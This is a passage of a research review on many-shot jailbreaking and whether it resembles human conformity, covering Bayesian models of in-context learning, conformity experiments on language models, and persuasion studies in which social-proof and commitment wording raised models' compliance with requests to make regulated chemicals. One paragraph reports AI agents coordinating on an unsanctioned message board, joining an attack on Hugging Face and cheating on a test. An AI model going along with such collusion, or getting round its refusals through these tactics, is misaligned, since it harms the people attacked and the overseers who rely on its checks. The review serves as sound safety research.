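Here *p* is the probability that the next answer is of the kind shown in the examples. *P*₊ is the probability of such an answer under the hypothesis that fits the examples, and *P*₋ is its probability under the alternative. ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses, and *k* adjusts for how informative each example is. *p* can't rise above *P*₊ however many shots there are, so the NLL levels off, as it does under a power law with a floor. The two curves can be hard to tell apart over the range of a typical experiment.

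Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian formula with Anthropic's two power laws and a logistic curve. They first used small transformers trained on artificial sequences from random processes with hidden states, a kind of data Xie's team had designed. Because the researchers had created the data, they knew the true prior probabilities, and their estimates from the models' behaviour roughly matched them. All four formulas fitted the full curves about equally well. When the team fitted them to only the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had the lowest average error, at 4.9% of the mean, compared with 6.2% for the ordinary power law.

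This advantage did not clearly carry over to real models. On seven Llama and Gemma chat models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the four formulas had average errors of 16.0% to 16.8%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore "do not claim to have proven" that language models are Bayesian learners.

Their formula does help interpret what refusal training changes. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its chat version and found that training had lowered the estimated prior probability of harmful behaviour. But with enough examples, the estimated probability of the harmful hypothesis still approached its maximum. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that ordinary training raised the intercept without reducing the exponent.

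The invented example shows how little protection a lower prior can give. If training cut the prior odds a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a billion, the odds would pass one to one at the 52nd shot instead of the 35th.

After Ackerman and Panickssery's training, additional examples stopped having an effect on most of their question sets. A lower prior can't explain this. In Bayesian terms, the training must have brought *L* close to 1, so that a bad example was no longer evidence about how the assistant would answer next. Arora and colleagues saw something partly similar in the small models they trained. A little further training mainly changed the priors, while more training also changed what the model was likely to produce under each hypothesis.

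Bigelow and colleagues took the power law as given and changed the assumption about evidence. In their account, each additional shot counts for less than the last, in proportion to *n*^(−α). Adding up these contributions over *N* shots gives

log odds = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

where *b* is the logarithm of the prior odds and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The probability is then S-shaped when one plots it against *N*^(1−α), and the transition is more gradual in the number of shots itself.

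If the invented prior is again one in a million and the first shot again multiplies the odds by 1.5, but the total evidence grows as the square root of *N* (α = 0.5), the odds don't pass one to one until the 1,161st shot.

Bayes' rule doesn't require the discount. Bigelow and colleagues added it to make the account fit the power laws that others had measured. There could be a Bayesian reason for it, since a hundred examples from one author are weaker evidence than a hundred from separate sources. But Bigelow and colleagues did not derive the discount from this kind of dependence between examples.

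They did test the formula more severely than by fitting a single curve. If steering acts on the prior, it should add a constant to the log odds however many examples the prompt contains:

log odds = *am* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

where *m* is the strength of the steering and *a* is its effect per unit. The team fitted the four constants (*a*, *b*, γ and α) for some steering strengths and used them to predict Llama 3.1 8B's answers at others, with up to 128 examples. The predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 over five personality traits. For the number of examples at which the trait became more likely than not, the correlation was 0.97. Results were similar for two other small models, except that predictions of the crossover point were somewhat less accurate for one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B.

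These correlations are impressive, but they were measured under favourable conditions. The researchers chose traits they expected the models to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, and most of the tests allowed only two answers. The formula describes averages over many prompts better than it describes individual prompts. Very strong steering also broke the pattern and pushed the answers toward chance. It is unknown whether the formula would predict long harmful answers, where refusal training is strongest.

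### Does any of this involve other people?

The four explanations may be compatible, so strong evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against another. Bigelow and colleagues cite the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and how it does so. A model could use induction heads and task vectors to carry out something close to Bayesian inference. Dherin and colleagues likewise regard vectors like those used in steering as one part of the implicit weight change.

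None of the four mechanisms requires the model to represent other people, their approval or a group. Induction heads match one part of a text with another. A task vector describes a relation between inputs and outputs, such as the one between a fruit and its colour. The implicit weight change depends only on how the examples alter the output of attention. If these mechanisms are enough to explain many-shot jailbreaking, the model conforms to the examples without treating them as anyone's behaviour.

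The Bayesian account could include a social element, because its hypotheses can be about anything. Human writing often shows people's behaviour revealing what is acceptable in a particular place. A model trained on it could have learned a hypothesis such as "in this setting, assistants regard these questions as fine to answer". Examples of compliance would then be evidence of what is appropriate, which is how social proof works. The hypothesis could include what people in that setting approve of, but the account doesn't require the model to want their approval.

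A much simpler hypothesis, that the text will go on as it has so far, would produce the same curve. The fitted constants capture how strong the prior is and how much each example counts, but not what the hypothesis is about, so measuring the curve more precisely won't distinguish between the two hypotheses. A more informative test would keep the answers the same and change who appears to have given them. If the model treats the answers as evidence of what a group finds appropriate, its output should depend on whether they come from one person or many, and on who those people are.

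## How language models respond when told what others answered or did

Several teams have told a model in the prompt what other people or other models answered, usually in a sentence or a short list, and measured whether the model's own answer changed. Almost none of these prompts show the assistant complying with a request, so they test for social proof more directly than many-shot jailbreaking does.

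### Filling in a missing word

Most researchers ask a model many questions once each and count how often it switches to the majority's answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked each question hundreds of times instead. Unlike a person, a model doesn't remember its earlier answers when a new chat starts, so they could compare the distribution of answers with and without a group.

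The study tested six current models: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. Each model had to fill in the missing word in ten sentences, including one about a soup that looked plain but was surprisingly "___". Each model first filled each blank 100 times with any word it liked, and words it wrote at least five times counted as its preferred words. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never written. Compared with the tested model's favourite word, these left the meaning of the sentence nearly the same (near), kept part of it (medium) or changed it (far).

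The researchers then turned the blanks into multiple-choice questions, each with two of these words and two fillers. The model answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the same word. The group's word was always the one of the two non-filler words that the model chose less often when alone. The conformity shift is the share of answers that match the group's word when the group is present, minus the share when the model is alone.

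| The group's word, against the model's favourite | Average shift with ten others |
|---|---|
| Another of the model's preferred words | 49 points |
| Near in meaning | 30 points |
| Medium | 24 points |
| Far in meaning | 0 points |

For the preferred words, a single other participant shifted answers by 22 points. The shifts grew up to five participants, then changed by less than 3 points between five and ten. All six models conformed, but to different degrees. With ten others and two preferred words, the shift was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models picked a filler in only 583 of 197,976 answers, so the group was moving their answers between two particular words rather than just making them erratic.

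The zero for distant words doesn't prove the group had no influence on them. Suppose the group's answers make the odds of a word ten times as high. A word that the model picks 20% of the time when alone rises to 71%. A word that it picks once in 10,000 times rises to about once in 1,000, and would probably not appear in 100 trials. The same influence could produce a large shift for one word and no visible shift for another, much as the first few shots of a jailbreak have an effect that doesn't show up in a count of answers. Token probabilities would show whether this happened, but Rajasekaran and Vasileiou had no access to them.

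The experiment does show that these models mostly follow a group toward answers they might have given anyway. This is closer to Sherif's dark-room experiment, where people had only a vague estimate of their own, than to Asch's line experiment, where the group's answer was plainly wrong.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou match their two kinds of question to the two kinds of influence. If the group picks one of the model's preferred words, they call the influence informational, because the group may have resolved the model's uncertainty. If the group picks a word that the model never wrote, they call the influence closer to normative. They use these terms to label the two settings and don't claim that a model experiences social pressure. Even as a label, "normative" is doubtful here. A near-synonym that ten people suggest may be a good answer that the model hadn't produced, and someone who accepts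 a good suggestion isn't necessarily seeking approval.

### Wrong answers from one's own group and from another

A missing word has no single correct answer, so a model can follow the group without being wrong. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) used questions that do have one. Its nine question sets included a written version of Asch's line task, science exam questions and logic puzzles. Each of the 12 open-weight models tested answered alone and then again after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer. A model counted as conforming if it switched from its own answer to theirs.

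When the prompt didn't say who the others were, the models conformed 13.3% of the time on average. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, raised this average by conforming 40.8% of the time. The other eleven models averaged about 11%, and none exceeded 16.9%. Asch's participants yielded on 37% of the critical trials.

The team then added a sentence that put the model in a group, and labelled each of the others as a member of the same group or a different one. In one version the groups were Blue and Green, with no explanation of what the colours meant. In the others, the labels distinguished AI systems from people, or the model's own family from OpenAI's GPT models.

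| How the groups differed | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colours | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Both averages differ significantly from the 13.3% without labels, but the individual figures for the model's own family (16.4%) and for a human majority (11.8%) do not. Group labels shift conformity in the same direction in people. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity was 32% without group labels, 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when it belonged to another. An own-group majority raised conformity by 26 points in people and about 3 in models, while a majority from another group lowered it steeply in both.

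The colour version is the most informative because colour has no bearing on who is likely to be right. A model that used the others' answers only as evidence about the question should treat Blue and Green participants alike, but these models were about four times as likely to follow a wrong Blue majority as a wrong Green one. This difference is consistent with output that depends on whose behaviour the text describes. Neither induction heads nor the task vectors that researchers have studied so far would obviously produce such a dependence. The models need not feel that they belong to a group to behave this way, since they could have learned from human writing that members of a group side with each other.

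Conformity also changed with another label that had little bearing on the questions. It rose to 19.6% when the prompt described the seven others as "safety-aligned" and fell to 6.2% when the prompt described them as not safety-aligned. A model might reasonably take this label as a sign of general quality, so the result is weaker evidence of a social effect than the result for the colours.

The team also added an eighth participant who gave the correct answer. In people, such an ally nearly eliminates conformity. In the models, an ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. Conformity to the model's own group was 16.4% with this ally and 16.7% without, and conformity to the other group was 8.3% with the ally and 7.6% without.

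When one group gave the wrong answer, a correct ally from the other group could raise or lower conformity. When the model's own group was wrong and a member of the other group gave the right answer, conformity to the wrong answer rose to 21.4%. When the other group was wrong and a member of the model's own group was right, it fell to 5.2%. The rise is hard to explain if models treat each participant's answer as evidence, because an added vote for the right answer should never make the wrong one more attractive. Earlier experiments without group labels, which Soffer and colleagues review, had mixed results. In one, a single correct ally increased conformity in most of the models tested, while in another, on visual tasks, even a small share of correct answers reduced it.

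All these results come from models that answered immediately. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step first, conformity to an unlabelled majority halved, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Conformity was 8.1% when the majority came from the model's own group and 5.6% when it came from the other group, and neither rate differed significantly from 6.7%. The only effect of identity that remained in the averages was that an ally from the model's own group reduced conformity to the other group, to 3.9%.

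Reasoning may have helped just because it made the questions easier, since models conform less when they can work out the answer. Soffer and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Qu, Fu and Hu in which reasoning made models less willing to accept a correct majority. If that result holds more widely, reasoning reduces the influence of others in general and doesn't make models much better at judging when to follow them.

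### When a majority is simply evidence

Someone who is unsure of an answer should move toward it on learning that ten others agree on it, just as they would trust a temperature more if ten thermometers agreed. A model that follows a reported majority may only be treating the others' answers as evidence in this way. That would still be social proof, which by definition means taking what others do as evidence. But following a majority doesn't show that the model is drawn to the group beyond what the group's answers are worth as evidence.

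We can test for such a pull by calculating how far the evidence justifies moving and checking whether models move further. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong et al., 2025) did this with nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played a doctor, a lawyer or an investment analyst and chose between two options that were equally likely at the outset. It received one clue of its own and the decisions of one to three advisers. The prompt stated how often a clue or an adviser was right, and this accuracy was the same for both within a scenario.

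With the accuracies known, Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. Each clue or decision adds log[*q*/(1 − *q*)] to the log odds of the option it favours, where *q* is its accuracy. Zhong and colleagues estimated the weight that the models actually put on each source:

log odds = *w*₁ · (own clue) + *w*₂ · (advisers' decisions)

Bayes' rule prescribes a weight of 1. A model relies on the source too much if its weight is higher, and too little if it is lower. For each weight, the table also gives in brackets how accurate the source would have to be for a perfect reasoner to rely on it that much.

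| Scenario | Stated accuracy of every source | Weight on own clue | Weight on advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 (67%) | 0.71 (65%) |
| Medical | 67% | 0.57 (60%) | 0.66 (61%) |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 (54%) | 1.55 (58%) |

The models mostly behaved as the evidence objection predicts. They chose the more probable option in 85% to 100% of cases, and their stated confidence rose with the strength of the evidence. They relied on advisers too little in the investment and medical scenarios, and too much only in the legal scenario, where every source was barely better than chance. When a model's own clue and the advisers' decisions cancelled out exactly, it followed its own clue 61% of the time in the investment scenario and 40% in the legal one.

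Zhong and colleagues interpret the legal result as a "normative-like" shift, in which a very uncertain model relies on the crowd. The evidence for this is weak. A weight of 1.55 amounts to treating advisers who are right 55% of the time as if they were right 58% of the time. The level of uncertainty also changed together with the subject, so the cause could be something about legal cases. And the scenario gave the model nobody to please. The accuracies in brackets are equally consistent with the models treating advisers as moderately reliable, at around 58% to 65%, almost regardless of the accuracy stated in the prompt. That would explain why they overrated the worst advisers and underrated the best, but not why, in the legal scenario, they gave their own equally accurate clue only about half the weight.

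If something social is involved, it might matter whether the others are people or machines, which is relevant to many-shot jailbreaking because the answers in the prompt come from an AI assistant. The findings differ. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, models gave practically identical weight to human and AI advisers. Soffer's models conformed more to a wrong majority of AI systems than to one of humans. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports Meincke and Shapiro as saying that models were more likely to do something if told that a survey of people favoured it, whereas a survey of AIs had no effect. The tasks and models differed, and Dolan gives no figures for the surveys, so we can't yet say whether people or AIs influence a model more.

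### A vote that others can see

A more direct way to address the evidence objection is to keep the evidence the same and change only the audience. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote in an imaginary 20-person meeting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt said that the model preferred one fruit and that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. The researchers varied a sentence about the circumstances and ran each version 120 times. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

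| What the prompt said | Compared with | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can see how each member voted | The ballot is secret | 4 of 6 |
| The vote counts in a performance review | It doesn't count | 5 of 6 |
| The model will go on working with these colleagues | It won't meet them again | 4 of 6 |
| The colleagues have looked at the room | They haven't seen it | 5 of 6 |

The last row concerns informational influence, since people who know the room's walls and lighting are better judges of what would look good there. The other three concern normative influence. Whether a ballot is secret doesn't affect which fruit would look better, so the extra conformity under a named ballot can't come from evidence about the fruit. This experiment is the section's clearest case of models responding to something other than the information in the others' answers.

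The models varied widely. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but did react strongly to the performance review. The smaller Llama didn't conform in any of the four conditions, while the larger one already conformed every time under a named ballot, so a continuing relationship could not raise its rate further. Bito and colleagues also invented records of past meetings in which everyone had sided with one speaker. Four of the six models then followed that speaker more often, and three were more likely to follow a stranger who wore the same colour of shirt.

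However, the choice was trivial, and the model lost nothing by abandoning a preference that the prompt had assigned to it a few lines earlier. A sentence about performance reviews may also work as a hint. A person who read it in an experiment would guess that the experimenter was interested in social pressure, and might act accordingly. A model that has learned how such stories usually continue could produce the same votes without anything like a wish for approval. The results do support the claim that a described audience changes the model's output in the same direction as it changes people's behaviour.

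Bito and colleagues also looked inside the larger Llama model to see whether the two kinds of influence differ there. They recorded its activations just before it cast its vote, once with a named ballot and once with a secret one, and subtracted one from the other. This gives a vector for the effect of publicity at each layer. They obtained a second vector for the effect of well-informed colleagues in the same way, and then compared the two by their cosine similarity:

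cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* and *b* are the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. The value is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The value was below zero up to about the 25th layer and rose rapidly in the last five layers, where the model prepares its output.

The researchers suggest that the two kinds of influence may have different internal mechanisms, and they describe the analysis as ongoing. The result fits that idea but is only weak evidence for it, because sentences about different topics should produce different activations whether or not they affect the vote. One pair of prompts differed in a sentence about ballots, and the other in a sentence about walls and lighting. Separating the two explanations would require pairs of sentences that differ in topic but have no influence on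 conformity.

Groups of models can also develop norms that no experimenter wrote into the prompt. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, report that OpenAI agents on an unsanctioned message board set up coordination norms and pressed one another to take risks for the "collective". The investigation also found that in over 90% of the cases where an agent was active at the time of an attack on the company Hugging Face, it quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned both a general inclination to help their "peers" and the attack's usefulness for their shared goal of cheating on a test, so one can't tell how much the example of the others contributed.

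### Harmful requests and the "parahuman" claim

Unlike the four experiments with reported answers or votes, the one by Meincke and colleagues used requests that a model should refuse. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, for help with making regulated chemicals, and measured whether the models complied more often when the prompt contained persuasive wording.

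The team tested Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion. For each, they wrote a prompt that used the principle and a control prompt that did not. They ran every combination of three models, six chemicals, seven principles and two kinds of prompt 500 times, for 126,000 conversations. Another model rated whether each reply refused, gave partial help or complied fully, and its ratings agreed well with those of two people. Counting partial help as compliance, the models complied with 35.3% of the control prompts and 51.3% of the persuasive ones.

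| Principle | What the wording appeals to | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The standing of an expert | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | Having already granted a related request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour received | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | A lack of time | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | What others commonly do | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% |

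All seven increases were statistically significant. Compliance also rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of those increases were significant. The team warns against reading the table as a ranking of the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on the wording of the prompts. Even without persuasion, compliance with the same requests ranged from 19% to 57% in the control column, depending on the wording around them.

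The social proof result is the closest this literature has to a test of whether reports of others' behaviour can weaken a refusal, and it shows that they can. The 19-point rise is large compared with the average effect of short norm messages on people, which was a few percentage points at most. But the researchers deliberately chose chemicals for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Undecided people are also easier to sway, so the models may not be more suggestible than people in general.

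Here too, the model may answer more readily because it treats other people's requests as evidence, not because it is following a crowd. If many people ask for something, the person asking now is more likely to have an ordinary reason. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it did not vary who the others were or whether their behaviour was evidence about the request.

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning that a model acts as if it had human motives, such as wanting to fit in, although it has no experience of its own. They conjecture that this behaviour comes from training on human text and human ratings. Since persuasion still worked on models that reason before they answer, they suspect that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning. But they did not run the same models with reasoning switched off, so they could not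 measure how much protection reasoning gives. In Soffer's experiment, reasoning halved conformity.

"Parahuman" fairly describes the direction of these effects. The study tested only models, so it can't show that they respond to persuasion as people do in detail. It also doesn't test the conjecture about human text. Testing that would require comparing models whose training text contained different amounts of the social behaviour in question.

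Newer models seem harder to persuade. In the team's preliminary study with the older GPT-4o mini, compliance rose from 33.4% to 72.1%, more than twice the increase in the main study, though some of the requests were milder, such as asking the model to insult the user. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely. Dolan reports that Meincke and Shapiro also noticed that a newer model's compliance drops sharply when it detects a persuasion tactic, as people's does when they realise someone is trying to persuade them. In Anthropic's tests of many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, the longest prompts generally worked best, even though a prompt with hundreds of harmful examples is an obvious tactic. Those tests used older models, so the age of the models may explain the contrast more than the mechanism does.

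The commitment prompts are the closest in form to many-shot jailbreaking, because only they included an earlier answer by the assistant to a related, easier request. Compliance rose by 36 points, the largest increase of the seven. The team attributes this to consistency with an earlier commitment, but the earlier answer is also a single shot, and a model that merely continued the pattern would also have complied more often.

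## Candidate human counterparts and what each predicts

A model that continues a pattern will often do the same thing as a model that stays consistent with its earlier answer, so the two explanations are only worth separating if they predict different results somewhere. The same is true of the other human processes that many-shot jailbreaking might resemble, of which there are at least half a dozen. They are easier to compare once it is clear how close a resemblance has to be to count as the same mechanism.

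### What "the same mechanism" can mean

Marr described information-processing systems at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to language models. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the procedure the system uses, including how it represents information. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

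One of Marr's examples was a cash register. A shopkeeper who adds up prices with a pencil solves the same problem as an electronic cash register, and in both cases the total must not depend on the order of the items. Their procedures differ if the shopkeeper adds columns of decimal digits and the register adds binary numbers, and the physical parts that carry out the addition are entirely different.

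People and language models are built from different parts, so the mechanism is not the same at the implementation level, though it could be at the computational level. Someone who has just joined a group and a model with a long prompt may both have to infer what is fitting to do next from what has happened so far. If the Bayesian account of in-context learning is right, both may approximate the same ideal solution.

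The answer isn't automatically yes, though. Ku and colleagues point out that pretraining on next-token prediction still affects a model's behaviour. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Asch's participants had to say which line matched, which is a different task from predicting what a person in their seat would say. Later training on human ratings adds other objectives, but nobody knows how completely they replace prediction.

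Most of the disagreement is about the algorithmic level. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers understand very well what a model runs on but find it much harder to work out the procedure behind its decisions. Cognitive psychologists have the same difficulty with people, so they change the task and see how the errors change. Each candidate below predicts which changes will matter.

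### Whose answers the prompt contains

Asch's participants heard other people's answers, whereas a many-shot prompt presents the answers as the assistant's own earlier turns. The nearest human equivalent would be a diary with hundreds of entries forged in your handwriting. If models do treat text in the assistant's role as their own, this makes many-shot jailbreaking harder to explain by the influence of other people.

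About half of the open-weight models in one study seem to distinguish their own messages from other text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same message in an assistant turn, a user turn or a system message (where developers put their instructions), so that only the apparent source differed. In 13 of 25 models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of the 13 could also report the source. For example, when asked who had written the message, Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for the assistant version and at most 0.07 for the others.

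The team then edited the activations of six of these seven models. Removing the few directions that carried the difference made the models stop claiming their own messages. Adding those directions to a user's message made the models claim that message as their own, though in some cases only slightly more often. In models that carry the mark, a message's position in the conversation is enough for the model to treat it as its own, even if the model didn't write it. In the other twelve, the distinction between "mine" and "someone else's" may have little influence.

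### Influence from other people

The classic evidence for informational influence is that Deutsch and Gerard's participants made nearly as many errors when they were anonymous as when they sat face to face. If many-shot jailbreaking works this way, the model treats the answers in the prompt as evidence that answering is appropriate here. The examples should then count for less if the prompt gives another reason for them, for instance that the assistant was malfunctioning. Each further answer from the same assistant should also add less, because it mostly repeats the evidence from earlier answers. Answers from someone else should have much the same effect, as long as that source seems reliable.

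Normative influence needs an audience, and the usual many-shot prompt has none to praise the answers or object to them. Bito and colleagues found that describing an audience changes how models vote, so models have some sensitivity to audiences. However, the attack works without describing one.

Treating the user as the audience doesn't by itself explain why the number of examples matters. Even if the model has learned to please users through training on human ratings, the user wants the last question answered just as much when the prompt contains one example as when it contains two hundred. More examples could have an effect by making clearer what the user wants, but that is a different explanation, which psychologists call demand characteristics.

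### Consistency with one's own past

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser demonstrated the foot-in-the-door effect in 1966. They had someone ask Californian householders to put up a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. About 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those whom a different person had asked two weeks before to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Even an earlier request to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, which had nothing to do with driving, raised agreement to about 47%.

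Daryl Bem's self-perception theory offers an explanation: people often work out their own attitudes as an outsider would, from what they have done and the circumstances in which they did it. In an earlier experiment, participants had received either $1 or $20 for telling someone that a dull task was fun. In 1967 Bem described that experiment to people who had not taken part, and they guessed that a man paid $1 had liked the task more than a man paid $20. The original participants' own reports had shown the same difference. Unlike $20, $1 is too little to explain why the man would lie, so he appears to have meant what he said. On this theory, a householder who has put up a small sign concludes that he is the sort of person who does such things.

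The theory suits language models rather well, because a model has only the transcript to go by, as an outsider would. Critics could object to it as an account of people, who can also consult their feelings and memories.

If consistency explains many-shot jailbreaking, the effect should disappear when the prompt attributes the answers to someone else. On Bem's version, it should also shrink when the transcript shows an outside reason for the answers, comparable to the $20 payment. The parallel with the lawn signs is imperfect because Freedman and Fraser began with a small request, while the examples in the jailbreak are typically as harmful as the final question.

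Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran almost exactly this test on a harmless task in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then let it answer again. In most versions, it first received advice that supposedly came from another model. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid its first answer and 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed it. When the prompt credited the first answer to a different model, showing that answer made no significant difference (33.2% shown, 31.3% hidden).

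This is good evidence for consistency and against plain copying, since a visible answer had an effect under one description and none under another. But other people's answers still influenced the model. When its own answer was hidden, contrary advice changed its answer 85% of the time, and its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule.

In another version, however, the task was to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model rejected this forged answer 74.5% of the time. An earlier answer seems to influence the model when it is uncertain, and much less when the correct answer is clear. If so, we would expect one forged answer to do little against a firmly trained refusal, and one shot had almost no effect on Claude 2.0. The latitude quiz doesn't show whether hundreds of forged answers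 together act as a commitment. Meincke and colleagues found a rise from 47% to 83% with commitment prompts, which is closer to the jailbreak, but they did not test what happens when the earlier answer is someone else's.

### When the past is a forgery

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed that people sometimes accept faked behavior as their own. They asked participants to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and many went on to justify a choice they hadn't made. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

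Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the swap with text. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses, and on four trials each, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the swaps. One participant praised a swapped-in response as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet.

People are harder to fool about things they care about. In studies of moral and political attitudes that Wu reviews, participants caught between a third and a half of the reversals. But when people miss the forgery, it can affect what they do next. Swapping the faces people had chosen changed their later choices between faces, and reversing their answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. Choice blindness most resembles many-shot jailbreaking in this effect, where a forged record of conduct leads to matching conduct.

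Wu also tested fifteen models by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. The models had an advantage over the people, because their real choice was still in the prompt. When the first turn contained only the model's choice, without its reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. A many-shot prompt contains a forged record and no true version to compare it with, so the swapped photograph is a closer parallel than Wu's test of models.

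### Habit and priming

The remaining human processes need neither a group nor a sense of one's own past. Abraham Luchins demonstrated one of them, the set effect or *Einstellung*, in 1942 with puzzles about water jars. For example, people might have to measure out 100 quarts using jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-quart jar once and the 3-quart jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several puzzles that needed this method, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 quarts and asked for 20. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Hardly anyone who had skipped the earlier puzzles used the long method, but most people who had done them did, and many of these people then failed a puzzle that took only one subtraction and that the old method couldn't solve.

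Many-shot jailbreaking fits the set effect in some ways. The set effect predicts that the same thing should happen with harmless material, and it did with Anthropic's trivia questions. It also helps explain the experiment with mixed topics. Luchins changed the numbers from puzzle to puzzle but kept the method the same. Similarly, examples on many different topics have nothing in common except that the assistant answers, so answering is the "method" that carries over to a new topic. A model that has seen eight examples of insults and then insults someone who asks about guitars looks much like a person who starts with the large jar because the earlier puzzles required it.

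The analogy fits refusals less well. A mental set keeps people from finding a solution they would otherwise have found, but refusing doesn't require finding a solution. Luchins's participants also achieved their goal, since the long method did produce 20 quarts. Completing the analogy would require identifying a model's goal when it answers a dangerous question, and the water-jar experiments offer no way to do that.

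Syntactic priming works on a smaller scale. In 1986 Kathryn Bock told participants that they were in a memory experiment and had them repeat sentences aloud and describe unrelated pictures. After repeating a sentence like "The teacher gave a book to the girl", they tended to describe the next picture with the same construction ("The man is handing a cup to the woman" rather than "The man is handing the woman a cup"), regardless of topic. If many-shot jailbreaking is priming, the form of the examples should carry over more reliably than their content, and it shouldn't matter much who produced them.

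*Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) examined dialogues in which a model took over from one of two human speakers. People's wording resembled their own earlier turns more than their partner's, and on most measures the model's wording was likewise closer to the earlier turns of the speaker it had replaced. Models therefore seem to keep track of whose turn they are continuing, even in style.

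The main objection to priming is that Bock's speakers were choosing between two equally good ways of saying the same thing, whereas answering and refusing say different things. The objection is somewhat weaker for a model, because the first few words of a reply often settle whether it will be a refusal. Still, priming usually shifts people's preferences only modestly, and nothing in Bock's results suggests it could overcome a strong reason to say something else.

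### Inferring the part one is meant to play

In a 1962 paper, Martin Orne argued that participants look for the purpose of an experiment and try to behave as a good participant should. He called the cues that reveal the purpose "demand characteristics". He had wanted a task so pointless that no participant would keep at it, so he gave people 2,000 sheets of random numbers to add up, took away their watches and told them to carry on until he came back. Orne gave up after five and a half hours, before they did. In another version, participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, and they still continued for hours. They had decided that the task must be a test of endurance.

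A prompt with hundreds of answered questions leaves little doubt about what its writer expects. On this account, the examples work because they show the model what the user wants, so the effect should stop growing once more examples no longer make this clearer. It should persist even if the prompt attributes the answers to someone else, because the user still wants the same thing. Orne suggested describing the procedure to people who don't take part and asking them what they think the experimenter hopes to see, a check that would be easy to adapt to models. If the account is right, a model's guess about what the user wants should become more confident at about the same rate as its compliance rises as examples are added.

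Wu's results make the account plausible. Models that firmly corrected a false statement about their choice mostly gave in when the user described the choice correctly and pressed for the other one. The median rate of giving in across thirteen models was 91.4%. But a harmful request makes the user's wish obvious even without examples, and a trained model still refuses it. The examples might add the impression that the exchange is some sort of exercise. In 1968, Orne and Charles Holland made a similar point about Milgram's experiments, arguing that participants may have assumed that nobody would allow real harm in a laboratory.

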